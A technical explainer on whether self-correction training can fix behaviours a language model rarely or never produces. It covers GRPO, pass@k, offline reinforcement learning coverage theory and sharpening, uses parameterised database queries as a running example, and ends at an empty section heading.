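# Can Self-Generated Corrections Fix Behaviours a Model Never Produces Correctly?

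## How self-correction training works, and what "never" can mean

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers usually improve a model with examples or scores from outside, but a model can also supply its own examples. In a self-correction pipeline, the model attempts a task, criticises the attempt and writes a revision, then trains on the revisions that pass some check. This saves people from writing out the right answers, but because every candidate answer comes from the model, it is unclear what the pipeline can do about a behaviour the model never gets right. That depends largely on what "never" means, because people use the word for several quite different situations.

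### One turn of the loop

Suppose a developer wants a coding model to write safe database code. When a user asks for a function that looks up a customer by name, the model pastes whatever the customer typed into the database command. Anyone who types a piece of command language in place of a name can then read or wipe the table. The safe version is a parameterised query, which hands the name to the database separately, as data. One turn of the pipeline runs like this:

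1. Attempt. The prompt contains the task alone. The model writes the function, with the name pasted in.
2. Critique. The prompt now contains the task, the attempt and a fixed instruction to look for faults. The model writes the critique. Some pipelines add an error message or a test result here, which brings in information that the model did not write.
3. Revision. The prompt contains the task, the attempt and the critique. The model writes a new function.
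4. Check. A verifier (a program or judge that marks an attempt as correct or incorrect) runs the function on a hostile input and returns a verdict.
5. Training. The developer drops the attempt and the critique from the prompt, and trains the model to write the surviving revision in answer to the task alone.

If the parameterised query does not appear at step 3, the later steps cannot introduce it, because a check can only reject outputs and this kind of training only teaches the model to copy the examples it is given.

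Published methods differ in what checks the answer and in which text the model learns to produce. The self-refinement recipe in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) has the model write a draft, then asks it to review the draft carefully and write a better version. In a self-rewarding variant from the same paper, the model scores its own answer from 0 to 5 against a rubric. An older design by Welleck and colleagues, which *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) describes, trains a separate corrector network on triplets of input, first try and correction, and favours corrections that raise the score while staying close to the first try. Most early self-correction happened only while the model was in use; *ScRPO* (2025) is one of the methods that move it into training. In *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, Light, Cui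 and colleagues (2026) trained only on the model's explanation of its attempt, and got a few successes on tasks where all 64 earlier attempts had failed.

### Training as a change in the odds

Given a prompt *x*, a model defines a probability distribution over responses *y*, written π(*y* | *x*). This distribution is called a policy, and the base model is the policy before the training under discussion.

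The simplest training step is to fine-tune the model on the samples that passed the check, which makes those responses more probable. Suppose the loop has no critique step, and let *c* be the chance that a sampled response passes. A perfect fit to the kept samples would raise the probability of each passing response from π(*y* | *x*) to π(*y* | *x*)/*c* and reduce that of each failing response to zero. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) shows that training on pass/fail rewards, with a penalty for drifting from the base model, gives the same distribution in the limiting case. The probabilities of all passing responses grow by the same factor, so a style of solution that was rare among the correct ones stays rare among them. When *c* is zero, there are no samples to keep and the formula is undefined.

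When a critique is added, the model samples its revision from π(*y* | *x*, attempt, critique), a different distribution from the one that produced the attempt. The revision may therefore be correct even if every first attempt fails. Training then teaches the model to produce the kept revisions from *x* alone. This is a form of self-distillation, which trains a model to reproduce without extra context what it does when given that context.

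### GRPO and the group that fails together

Many pipelines use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a verifier supplies the reward, in place of plain fine-tuning. The commonest algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It samples a group of *G* attempts at the same problem, gives each a reward *r* of 1 or 0, and computes for each attempt an advantage:

*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

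Training then makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and attempts with negative ones less likely.

If two of eight attempts at the database function pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing attempt about −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so the numerator of each advantage is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, but implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so all eight advantages are exactly 0. The reward term then contributes nothing to the update, even if the eight functions failed in different ways and one was a single character from working.

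Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the general rule. If *k* of *G* attempts pass, the update equals √(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G* times the difference between the average direction favouring the correct attempts and the average direction favouring the incorrect ones. For a group of eight, that multiplier is 0.5 when four attempts pass, 0.33 when one passes and 0 when none do.

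If the success rate is *p*, all *G* attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*G*. At a success rate of 1%, 92% of groups of eight are all-failure groups. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* that when *p* is small, the chance of a mixed group is roughly *Gp*, so a tenfold drop in the success rate means about a tenfold drop in usable groups. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, logged a training run on grade-school arithmetic problems with groups of four. Of 800 groups, 55% failed together and another 14.5% passed together, which is equally useless to GRPO. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, discard unanimous groups and keep sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. This avoids wasted updates but also removes the hardest problems from the batch.

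The zero arises because each attempt is scored relative to its own group, and other scoring rules avoid it. Nie and colleagues scored each attempt +1 or −1 regardless of the group, so when every attempt fails, training still makes them all less likely. With groups of four, this took a 9-billion-parameter model from 25.5% to 73.8% on the arithmetic test, while their GRPO variant reached 28.4%. With groups of eight the gap was much smaller, 85.8% against 81.7%, and on harder mathematics the fixed score did slightly worse. Making wrong answers less likely frees probability but doesn't direct it to the right ones, and in their derivation the useful part of the update is proportional to how much the success rate can move. A 2-billion-parameter model that failed on most problems did not improve.

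When every attempt in a group fails, the model's performance on that problem can still change through the rest of training, because all problems share one network. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, Zhu and Han (2026) identified 147 of 2,000 competition problems that the small open model Qwen3-1.7B had failed in all 64 attempts at each. They then ran ordinary GRPO on all 2,000. The chance of solving one of the 147 within eight attempts rose to about 24% after 300 to 400 steps and stayed there for the remaining 800 or so.

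### Counting successes: pass@k

That last figure is a pass@*k* score with *k* = 8. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled attempts at a problem is correct. For a single problem with success rate *p*, it equals 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A success rate of 1% gives a pass@8 of 8%, a pass@64 of 47% and a pass@1,024 above 99.9%.

Nobody knows *p* exactly, so evaluators draw *n* attempts, count *c* correct ones and use the estimator from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*:

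pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts picked from the pool of *n* are all failures. With one success in 64, pass@8 is 12.5%. Putting 1/64 into the simpler formula gives 11.8%, and Chen and colleagues showed that this shortcut is consistently too low. The estimator assumes that the *n* attempts are independent draws for the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states this condition explicitly because evaluators sometimes break it. With no successes, the estimate is 0 for every *k* up to *n* and gives no information about larger *k*.

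### Zero, too rare, or only under this prompt

In the strictest sense, "the model never does it" means that the behaviour lies outside the model's exact support, the set of responses to which it gives a probability above zero. Almost no behaviour lies outside this set. At each step, the network computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by dividing each token's exp(*z*) by the sum of exp(*z*) over all tokens. The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so every token has a positive probability. The probability of a finite response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also positive. As Wu and colleagues note, this holds for any response the generation rules permit.

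Sampling rules can reduce an output's probability to exactly zero. Wu and colleagues sampled with a "top-p" setting of 0.95, which keeps the most likely tokens until they make up 95% of the probability and discards the rest. If every safe query had to start with a discarded token, sampling could never produce one, even though the network gave it a positive probability. A limit on response length also rules out any solution longer than the limit.

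A response in the exact support can still be too unlikely to appear in practice. A particular 500-token function whose tokens each have probability one half has a probability of about 10^−150. Many differently worded functions would count as safe, so what matters is the total probability of all responses the verifier would pass, but that can also be tiny. A more practical notion is effective support, the set of responses likely enough to appear within a stated number of samples. Wu and colleagues measured something close to it, the set of questions on which a model produces at least one verified success in a fixed number of attempts. Their base model solved none of a set of dice-probability puzzles with one, two or four attempts per puzzle. It solved 2% with eight attempts, 48% with 1,024, and all of them with 8,192. Anyone who had stopped at four attempts would have reported that the model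 never solves these puzzles, though some of the late successes may be lucky guesses because the verifier read only the final fraction.

In the remaining case, the model fails with this prompt but succeeds when the prompt contains more information. Conditional support is what the model can produce when its prompt also contains feedback, a hint, a principle or an example. On the 147 problems above, Zhu and Han measured a pass@8 of 2.2% with the problem alone, 34% when the prompt also included the first quarter of a stronger model's solution, and 85% when it included the full solution. A quarter of a solution is a lot of help, though, and a self-correction pipeline has only the model's own critique and perhaps some test output.

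*DecompGym* (2026), a benchmark on which models design algorithms for optimisation problems, comes closer to that situation. Of 972 model-problem pairs, 119 failed on the first attempt. Retrying after reflecting on the feedback solved 94 of these, while starting afresh from the original task solved 67. With up to ten attempts, the two methods solved 970 and 963 of the 972 pairs. On this benchmark, feedback mostly brought success sooner, since resampling without it eventually solved nearly all of the same problems.

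Success with a hint guarantees some success without it, and Xia and colleagues worked out how much. The unhinted success rate is at least *p*ₕ × exp(−ρ). Here *p*ₕ is the success rate with the hint, and ρ is the average, over correct hinted responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability with the hint to its probability without it. If the hinted rate is 30% and correct responses are typically 1,000 times more likely with the hint, the unhinted rate is at least 0.03%. A behaviour can therefore be within conditional support and still be far too rare to sample from the bare prompt.

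### What a run of failures rules out

Since exact zeros are scarce, "never" is nearly always a claim about a budget, and it is possible to say how strong a claim. If the true success rate is *s*, then *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *s*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *s* gives the highest rate that the failures leave standing at 95% confidence:

*s* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

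For large *n*, this limit is close to 3/*n*. The last column of the table gives the chance that one further GRPO group of eight would contain at least one success if the true rate equalled that limit.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still allowed | Chance of a success in the next eight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 31% | 95% |
| 64 | 4.6% | 31% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | 2.3% |
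| 8,192 | 0.037% | 0.29% |

These are upper limits, and the true rates may be far lower. If all 147 problems were equally hard, Zhu and Han's pass@8 of 2.2% would correspond to a success rate of about 0.3% per attempt, well under the 4.6% upper limit for 64 failures. Zhu and Han also say that the rate is not zero.

Other papers are less careful. Bay and Yearick use 215,608 mathematics problems with 64 attempts at each, and treat the 4% that were never solved as problems on which no group size could produce a signal. But a model with a 4.6% chance of solving a problem would still fail all 64 attempts about 5% of the time. Nie and colleagues write that their model never generates a correct answer on 57.5% of prompts, but their figures are consistent with exactly two attempts per prompt. A model with a 78% success rate would fail both attempts about 5% of the time. With a limit of 512 tokens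 per response, the same base model solved 97% of 200 questions from the same benchmark at least once in 100 attempts. The main training runs cut responses off at 256 tokens, which may explain some of the failures.

A developer who has watched the coding model paste in the customer's name 64 times in a row does not yet know which case this is. If a sampling rule blocks the safe query, more attempts are useless. The guarantees of off-policy reinforcement learning also no longer hold, because the concentrability coefficient, a ratio that measures how far the data miss what a better policy would do, becomes infinite. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the obstacle is the amount of sampling needed. If it writes a safe query as soon as its own critique mentions hostile input, the loop has correct examples to train on from the first turn, but the model must still write safe queries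 when the critique is gone. The proofs and experiments have to establish which of these kinds of "never" stops the pipeline.

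## What off-policy reinforcement learning proves about missing data

A self-correction pipeline uses text from one model to train a model that should behave differently. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) calls a method off-policy when it learns about a target policy from data that another policy generated. In offline reinforcement learning, the strictest form, the learner receives a fixed dataset and cannot collect more. Researchers study this setting for uses such as healthcare and driving, where trial and error is expensive or dangerous. Their theorems show fairly precisely what a learner can do when the data rarely or never contain the best choice.

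### Comparing two policies

Let μ be the data policy, which made the choices in the dataset, and π the target policy, which the learner wants to evaluate or become. Start with a single decision, in which each action *a* earns a reward between 0 and 1. The average reward in the data estimates what μ earns. To estimate what π earns, the learner multiplies each reward by the importance ratio of the action behind it:

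*w*(*a*) = π(*a*) / μ(*a*)

If the behaviour policy μ picks action B one time in ten and the target policy π always picks B, each reward from B is multiplied by 10 and each reward from A by 0. The average of these weighted rewards is correct in expectation but noisy. When B always gives a reward of 1, a single weighted reward has a variance of 1/μ(B) − 1, which is 9 here and 9,999 if μ picks B once in 10,000 attempts. If μ never picks B, the dataset contains no rewards from B, and the estimate is 0 whatever B's true value is.

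In longer tasks, a policy's early choices also affect which situations it meets later, so the ratio has to compare visits. Let *d*^π(*s*, *a*) be the share of steps on which π is in state *s* and takes action *a*, with later steps counting for less, and let μ(*s*, *a*) be the share of the data with that combination. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, define the single-policy concentrability coefficient as the largest ratio between the two:

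*C*^π = max over (*s*, *a*) of *d*^π(*s*, *a*) / μ(*s*, *a*)

*C*\* is *C*^π when π is the best possible policy. It equals 1 when that policy collected the data. Much of the earlier theory used a more demanding all-policy coefficient, the largest *C*^π over every policy π.

If a dataset is 90% A and 10% B, the coefficient is 1.11 for the policy that always picks A and 10 for the policy that always picks B, so the all-policy coefficient is 10. *C*\* is 1.11 if A is the better action, in which case the shortage of B hardly matters, and 10 if B is better. The learner cannot determine *C*\* from the data, because it depends on which action is best.

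### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose the data policy always picks action A, which gives a reward of 0.5. Action B gives a reward of 0 in one possible world and 1 in another. Both worlds produce the same dataset, so any learning method must pick B with the same probability *q* in both.

The wrong choice earns 0.5 less than the right one, so a learner that picks B with probability *q* has an expected loss of 0.5*q* if B pays 0 and 0.5(1 − *q*) if B pays 1. These two losses add up to 0.5, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more. Tossing a fair coin gives an expected loss of 0.25 in both cases, which is the lowest possible worst-case loss. More records of A or a better algorithm would not reduce it, because the argument covers every possible rule for turning the dataset into a choice.

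If the data policy picks B once in 10,000 attempts on average, the problem goes from impossible to solvable with enough data. In the world where B is better, *C*\* falls from infinity to 10,000. A single B in the dataset now shows whether B is better, because its reward is either 0 or 1. The learner has to guess only if the dataset contains no B, which has probability (1 − 1/10,000)^*N* after *N* attempts. The smallest worst-case loss that any method can guarantee is 0.25 times that probability.

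| Attempts in the dataset | Chance that none is B | Smallest worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 99.4% | 0.248 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.226 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 0.092 |
| 30,000 | 5% | 0.012 |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 0.00001 |

Noisy rewards make this worse. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove their main lower bound with nearly the same pair of worlds, but A gives a reward of 1 half the time, and B gives a reward of 1 with a probability slightly above or slightly below one half. If that probability is either 0.6 or 0.4, telling the two worlds apart with a 5% error rate takes about 65 trials of B. If B occurs once per 10,000 attempts, collecting those trials takes about 650,000 attempts.

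Their general result is that when *C*\* is at least 2, every method has a worst-case expected loss of at least some fixed fraction of

min(1, √(*C*\*/*N*))

They also give a method that achieves this rate, up to a logarithmic factor. The number of attempts needed to reach a given loss therefore grows in proportion to *C*\*, and halving the loss takes four times as many attempts. If *C*\* is infinite, the lower limit on the loss is the same constant for every *N*, as in the two-world example. For tasks with several steps, their guarantee depends on *C*\* in the same way, but also worsens with the number of states and the length of the task.

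### Pessimism, and guarantees for longer tasks

The method that achieves this rate relies on pessimism, which means marking down actions in proportion to how little the data reveal about them. Picking the action with the best average reward can go wrong even when coverage is excellent. Suppose the best action always pays 0.5 and dominates the dataset, while many inferior actions pay 1 a quarter of the time. If one of these appears once and happens to pay 1, it has the highest average of all. Rashidinejad and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from each average:

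*b*(*a*) = √( log(2*K*/δ) / (2*N*(*a*)) )

Here *N*(*a*) is the number of times the action appears, *K* is the number of actions and δ is the tolerated chance of error. An action that never appears gets an average of 0 and a penalty of 1. With 100 records of A and δ = 0.01, A scores 0.5 − 0.17 = 0.33 in the first two-world example and B scores −1, so the learner picks A. It loses nothing if B is worthless and 0.5 if B is the better action. Its worst-case loss is twice that of the coin toss, but it never does worse than its data. In general, a pessimistic learner does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, but it does not try to find out whether an uncovered policy is better.

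An earlier and widely used guarantee comes from Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, and applies to problems with infinitely many states. Their algorithm learns a value function, an estimate of how much future reward each state is worth. In each round it draws a sample of states from a distribution μ and uses a simulator to try every action several times from each one. It then fits a function, such as a neural network, to the best average results. With high probability, the loss of the final policy is at most

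2γ/(1 − γ)² × *C*^(1/*p*) × (approximation error) + ε

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. For ordinary least-squares fitting, *p* is 2. The approximation error is how badly the chosen family of functions can fit the updated values. The part of the loss that more samples can remove is ε. *C* is a version of the all-policy coefficient that compares the states any sequence of policies might reach with the states in μ.

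Their proof implies that the number of sampled states needed for a given ε grows as *C*², apart from logarithmic factors. With least-squares fitting, the number of tries per state also grows in proportion to *C*, so the total number of simulator calls grows as *C*³. These amounts are sufficient but may not be necessary. If *C* is infinite, the guarantee is empty, but Munos and Szepesvári do not prove that learning then fails, and they note that little is known about whether their condition is needed. Because the simulator tries every action, their coefficient does not cover actions missing from the data. The impossibility result for those actions comes from the two-world argument. *Learning near-optimal policies with Bellman-residual minimization based fitted policy iteration* (Antos, Szepesvári and Munos, 2007) takes up the harder setting in which the learner has only one recorded trajectory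 of a fixed policy.

Good coverage is not always enough either. In a task with several steps, the learner must work out which early choices contributed to a later reward, often by choosing among candidate value functions. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, constructed problems with two actions and two candidate functions, where the candidates include the correct function for every policy and the all-policy coefficient is at most 16. Even so, the number of samples any method needs grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states, so a thousandfold increase in states raises this lower bound tenfold.

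Foster and colleagues attribute this to over-coverage, meaning that the data include states no policy can reach, which create misleading correlations with the states that matter. In a second construction, where the data come only from real policies, the minimum amount of data needed still grows either with a power of the number of states or exponentially with the coefficient or the length of the task. Standard guarantees avoid this by assuming completeness, which means that the approximation error in the formula above is zero. Foster and colleagues study data in which each step is recorded separately. A pipeline that grades whole responses and copies the ones that pass does not need to estimate the value of intermediate steps, so their result matters mainly for pipelines that learn such values for long tasks.

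### One round of a self-correction pipeline

We can apply the theory to a self-correction pipeline by treating the prompt *x* as the state, a complete response *y* as the action and the verifier's verdict as the reward. The data policy μ is the model writing revisions. Since training removes the attempt and the critique from the prompt, μ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that a revision comes out as *y*, averaged over the attempts and critiques the model might write first. The target policy is the model answering *x* correctly on its first attempt.

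The size of the coefficient depends on how strictly the developer defines that target. If the target is one exact wording of a 500-token function, the coefficient could be 10^150. The least demanding target is the distribution that a perfect fit to the kept samples would produce. It raises the probability of every passing response by the same factor, so **the coefficient is 1/*c***, where *c* is now the chance that a revision passes.

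If the coding model replaces the pasted-in customer name with a parameterised query once in 10,000 revisions, the coefficient is 10,000. If showing the model a failed test raises that rate to 5%, the coefficient drops to 20. In the theory, this feedback is a change to the data policy. Treating each token as a separate action gives the same number, because a fix that needs four unusual tokens, each with a probability of one in ten, still appears once in 10,000 revisions.

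The worst prompt in a set determines the coefficient, so a single prompt with *c* = 0 makes it infinite. But Rashidinejad and colleagues point out that the analysis can set the uncovered part aside and count its loss separately. Of Zhu and Han's 2,000 problems, 147 went unsolved. Even if the true success rate on those had been zero, setting them aside would have added at most 7.35 percentage points to the loss.

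One round of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning fits the offline setting well, because the model that writes the revisions stays fixed and the batch is complete before training starts. An accurate verifier also removes the noise from the rewards, so a prompt's contribution depends on whether at least one of its revisions passes, as in the table. With *c* at one in 10,000 and eight revisions per prompt, 99.9% of prompts would contribute no training example. The filter is in effect pessimistic, because it gives no credit to responses that have not been sampled.

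The analogy to language models is weakest in what the learner knows beforehand. In the two-world example, the learner has no information about B apart from the dataset. A language model has already been trained on a lot of text about databases, and because it uses the same parameters for every prompt, training on one prompt can change its answers to another.

### When the sampling policy moves

If the developer runs the loop again with the updated model, the second round has a new data policy and a new coefficient. Suppose *c* is one in 10,000 and the developer samples 10,000 revisions for the same prompt. The chance that at least one passes is 63%. If training on that example lifts the success rate to 1%, the coefficient falls to 100, and about 100 of the next 10,000 revisions will pass. Munos and Szepesvári similarly suggest moving their own algorithm's sampling distribution towards the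 states that the latest policy visits. They expect this to reduce *C*, but they leave the idea for future work and do not prove it.

With a pass/fail filter, however, the first success has to come from the original model, because the sampling policy doesn't change until there is a success to train on. Ten rounds of 1,000 revisions therefore have the same 63% chance of producing a pass as one round of 10,000. If *c* is zero, no round will produce a pass unless training on other prompts changes the model.

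Repetition can also make coverage worse. Suppose the check accepts A, although B would be better, and the model writes B once in 10,000 responses. A batch of 1,000 responses then has a 90% chance of containing no B. A model that fits such a batch perfectly will never write B again, so the coverage coefficient rises from 10,000 to infinity.

The two-world argument doesn't apply to a learner that can choose what to try next, because it can pick B once and observe the reward. In *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022) asked whether the coverage conditions of offline learning also make exploration efficient. Single-policy coverage does not, because data from the best policy have *C*\* = 1 in any environment, so the existence of such data doesn't show whether the problem is easy or hopeless. For example, a learner with a record of someone opening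 a lock with a ten-digit code has a coefficient of 1 and can open the lock at once, while a learner without the record faces ten billion possible codes.

For exploration, Xie and colleagues use a stronger property called coverability, *C*_cov, which is the lowest all-policy coefficient that any dataset could achieve. For a single decision, it equals the sum, over all actions, of the highest probability any available policy gives each action. Each of the lock's ten billion codes contributes 1, so *C*_cov is ten billion. When *C*_cov is small and completeness holds, the existing algorithm GOLF learns efficiently without access to the ideal dataset. Over *T* attempts at a task of *H* steps, its total loss is at most about *H*√(*C*_cov *T* log *F*), ignoring other logarithmic factors, where *F* is the number of candidate value functions.

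Unlike pessimistic algorithms, GOLF is optimistic. On each attempt it follows the most favourable value estimate that its data have not ruled out, which leads it towards promising actions it has not tested. A self-correction pipeline lacks this mechanism and samples from its own model, so it tries B only as often as the model already writes B.

Optimism alone would not be enough, because a language model has far too many possible responses to test. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^2,500 responses of 500 tokens. If the set of policies is unrestricted, *C*_cov for a single prompt is at least that large. A useful guarantee for language models therefore requires the assumption that trying one response reveals something about others.

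## What coverage theorems say about language models

The learner in the two-world example starts with no information about action B, but a language model has already been trained on a lot of text about databases before a self-correction pipeline begins. Theorems about language models therefore have to distinguish the information a model contains from how often that information appears in its samples.

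### Self-training adds no information

The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, limits what a model can gain from its own output. Let *W* stand for some facts about the world, such as which functions are safe, *M* for the base model and *M*′ for the model after training. If a program computes *M*′ from *M* and random numbers alone, then

I(*W*; *M*′) ≤ I(*W*; *M*)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. However often the model criticises, revises or ranks its own answers, the result holds no more information about *W* than the base model did.

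A verifier changes this because its verdicts bring in information from outside the model. A pass/fail verdict carries at most one bit, and far less when the outcome is predictable. If one revision in 10,000 passes, each verdict carries at most 0.0015 bits on average, so 10,000 verdicts supply at most about 15 bits.

Self-training can still help without a verifier, because a model may contain a good answer that is hard to extract. Huang, Block and colleagues call this process sharpening in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024). Training shifts probability towards the responses the model itself scores highly. Suppose a model starts its answer with token A 60% of the time and token B 40%. After A, ten continuations are equally likely, so each complete answer has a probability of 6%. After B, one continuation has a probability of 90%, so that complete answer has a probability of 36%. Greedy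 decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, starts with A and produces a 6% answer instead of the 36% one.

Computing the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most likely answer is NP-hard in the worst case, so nobody has a fast method that always works. A developer can instead sample many complete answers and fine-tune the model on the most likely one, which stores the result of the search in the model. Once one answer has more than half the probability, greedy decoding always finds it.

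Huang and colleagues tried this with 50 samples per problem. The accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small open model, rose by about 19% relative to greedy decoding on the MATH competition problems, but by only about 2% on grade-school arithmetic. In related tests without training, picking the most likely of many samples sometimes lowered accuracy, either because the model was too weak for its probabilities to indicate correctness or because the most likely answers were short ones that left out the reasoning. For most problems, at least one of the 50 samples was correct, so the gains came mainly from behaviour already within effective support.

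### Reward multiplies what is already there

With an outside reward *r*(*y*), developers commonly train a model to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. For a single prompt, the objective is

Σ π(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) log( π(*y*) / π_base(*y*) )

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, and β sets how much it counts. To find the best policy, define

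π\*(*y*) = π_base(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* is the sum of π_base(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives *r*(*y*) = β log(π\*(*y*)/π_base(*y*)) + β log *Z*. Putting this into the objective reduces it to β log *Z* minus β times the KL divergence between π and π\*. Since *Z* does not depend on π, the objective is highest when π equals π\*.

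If the base model gives a response zero probability, π\* does too, whatever the reward. Any positive probability can grow. With pass/fail rewards, the odds of a passing response are multiplied by exp(1/β), so a weak penalty can turn a very rare behaviour into the usual one:

| β | Factor applied to the odds | Pass rate at the optimum, starting from 1 in 10,000 | Starting from 1 in 10 billion | Starting from zero |
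|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 1.5% | 0.0000015% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 69% | 0.0002% | 0 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | over 99.99% | 4.6% | 0 |

The formula describes where training should end up if every reward is known. A real run estimates rewards from samples. If no sampled response passes, every observed reward is 0, and when all rewards are equal the formula gives the base model.

### How the number of samples grows with poor coverage

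Huang and colleagues measure coverage with the coefficient

*C*_cov = average over prompts of 1 / π_base(*y*\*(*x*) | *x*)

where *y*\*(*x*) is the best answer to prompt *x*. If the model writes the best answer 20% of the time on half the prompts and 1% of the time on the other half, *C*_cov is (5 + 100)/2 = 52.5. This is a relative of the concentrability coefficient, with an average over prompts in place of a maximum.

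If we sample *N* answers to a prompt, the probability of missing the best one is at most 1/(*N* × π_base(*y*\*)). Averaged over prompts, this probability is at most *C*_cov/*N*. When *C*_cov is 52.5, 1,050 samples per prompt are enough to keep the average below 5%.

The paper's lower bound shows that, in the worst case, no clever processing of the samples avoids this cost. It covers any method that draws a fixed number of responses per prompt and can see how probable each one was. Suppose the method must give the best answer more than half the probability on all but a fraction ε of prompts. For some class of possible base models, the total number of samples must then grow at least as fast as

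*C*_cov × *d* / ε²

where *d* measures how rich the class is. Sampling, keeping the top-scoring answer and fine-tuning on it matches this rate up to logarithmic factors. A variant that decides prompt by prompt when to stop sampling improves 1/ε² to 1/ε.

In these theorems, however, "best" means the answer to which the base model assigns the highest probability. Suppose the coding model writes the same unsafe function, which pastes in the customer's name, 99% of the time and writes a parameterised query once in 10,000 attempts. By this definition its coverage is nearly perfect, with a coefficient of 1.01, and sharpening would make the unsafe function even more common. With β = 1 and the model's own log-probability as the reward, the optimum squares every probability before rescaling, so the odds of the unsafe function over the safe query rise from 9,900 to 1 to about 98 million to 1. For a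 pipeline with a verifier, the relevant coefficient is still 1/*c*, or 10,000 here.

### Coverage as a profile

Like the concentrability coefficient, an average of inverse probabilities becomes infinite if a single prompt has no correct answer in the model's exact support. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use a finer measure. For a target policy π and a model π̂, their coverage profile is

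Cov_*N*(π ‖ π̂) = probability that π(*y* | *x*) / π̂(*y* | *x*) ≥ *N*

where the prompt *x* comes from the task and the response *y* from the target policy. It is the share of the target's behaviour that the model produces at least *N* times too rarely.

Suppose the target policy always gives one particular correct answer. The model gives that answer 5% of the time on 90% of prompts, once in 5,000 attempts on 9% of prompts, and never on the last 1%. The profile is 10% at *N* = 100 and 1% at *N* = 10,000, and stays at 1% for any larger *N*. More attempts per prompt can therefore give the loop correct answers on the middle 9% of prompts, but never on the last 1%.

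Chen and colleagues connect the profile to best-of-*N* sampling, which draws *N* responses and returns the one with the highest reward. If Cov_*M* is at most one half and *N* is at least 2*M* log(1/ε), best-of-*N* falls short of the target policy's average reward by at most Cov_*M* + ε. In the example, with *M* = 100 and ε = 1%, about 920 samples per prompt guarantee a shortfall of at most 11 percentage points. Lowering that bound to 2 points takes about 92,000 samples per prompt.

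Their converse is that for any model, any target policy and any *N* of at least 2, there is some pass/fail reward for which best-of-*N* falls short by at least half of Cov_2*N*. In the example, with 100 samples per prompt, the shortfall is at least 5 points. The proof uses a reward that only gives credit for responses the model writes much too rarely. Good coverage is therefore necessary for a guarantee that holds for every reward, but a particular task may require less. For instance, if the verifier checks only a final number, the model needs to cover that number but not the target's exact reasoning. Chen and colleagues call this answer-level coverage and note that it is a weaker requirement.

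The profile also shows why a lower training loss does not always give a better starting point. Chen and colleagues trained small networks to find paths through graphs, and the networks' coverage of the right paths sometimes got worse while their average fit to the training data kept improving. Average fit can improve through gains on common cases while rare, correct responses become rarer, and best-of-*N* depends on those rare responses. Developers usually cannot measure the profile directly, because that requires the target policy's probabilities.

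### Learning about answers that no one has sampled

So far, the only way to learn about an answer has been to sample it. If answers share features, testing some of them reveals the value of others. Suppose each answer is a function that has or lacks each of 20 features, and its reward is a constant plus a fixed but unknown weight for every feature it has. There are 1,048,576 combinations. If rewards are free of noise, the learner can find the constant and all the weights by testing the function with no features and the 20 functions with exactly one. It can then work out the best combination from these 21 tests, even if it has never seen it. Finding that combination by picking at random would take about a million attempts on average.

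Huang and colleagues prove a version of this for linear softmax models, in which the probability of a response is proportional to exp(φ(*x*, *y*) · θ), where φ is a list of *d* features and θ is a list of *d* weights. Their algorithm explores deliberately, using a bonus that favours informative responses. The number of samples it needs grows as a power of *d* and does not depend on *C*_cov. They also construct models for which *C*_cov grows exponentially with *d*, so their algorithm can need far fewer samples than one whose sample count scales with *C*_cov.

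The result assumes that the most probable answer is more likely than the second by a fixed factor, and that the algorithm can look up the probability of any response. Huang and colleagues call the example "quite stylized", because anyone who knew θ could compute the sharpened model directly. The example still shows that the lower bound is about worst cases in which responses share too little structure.

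### Few verdicts, many samples

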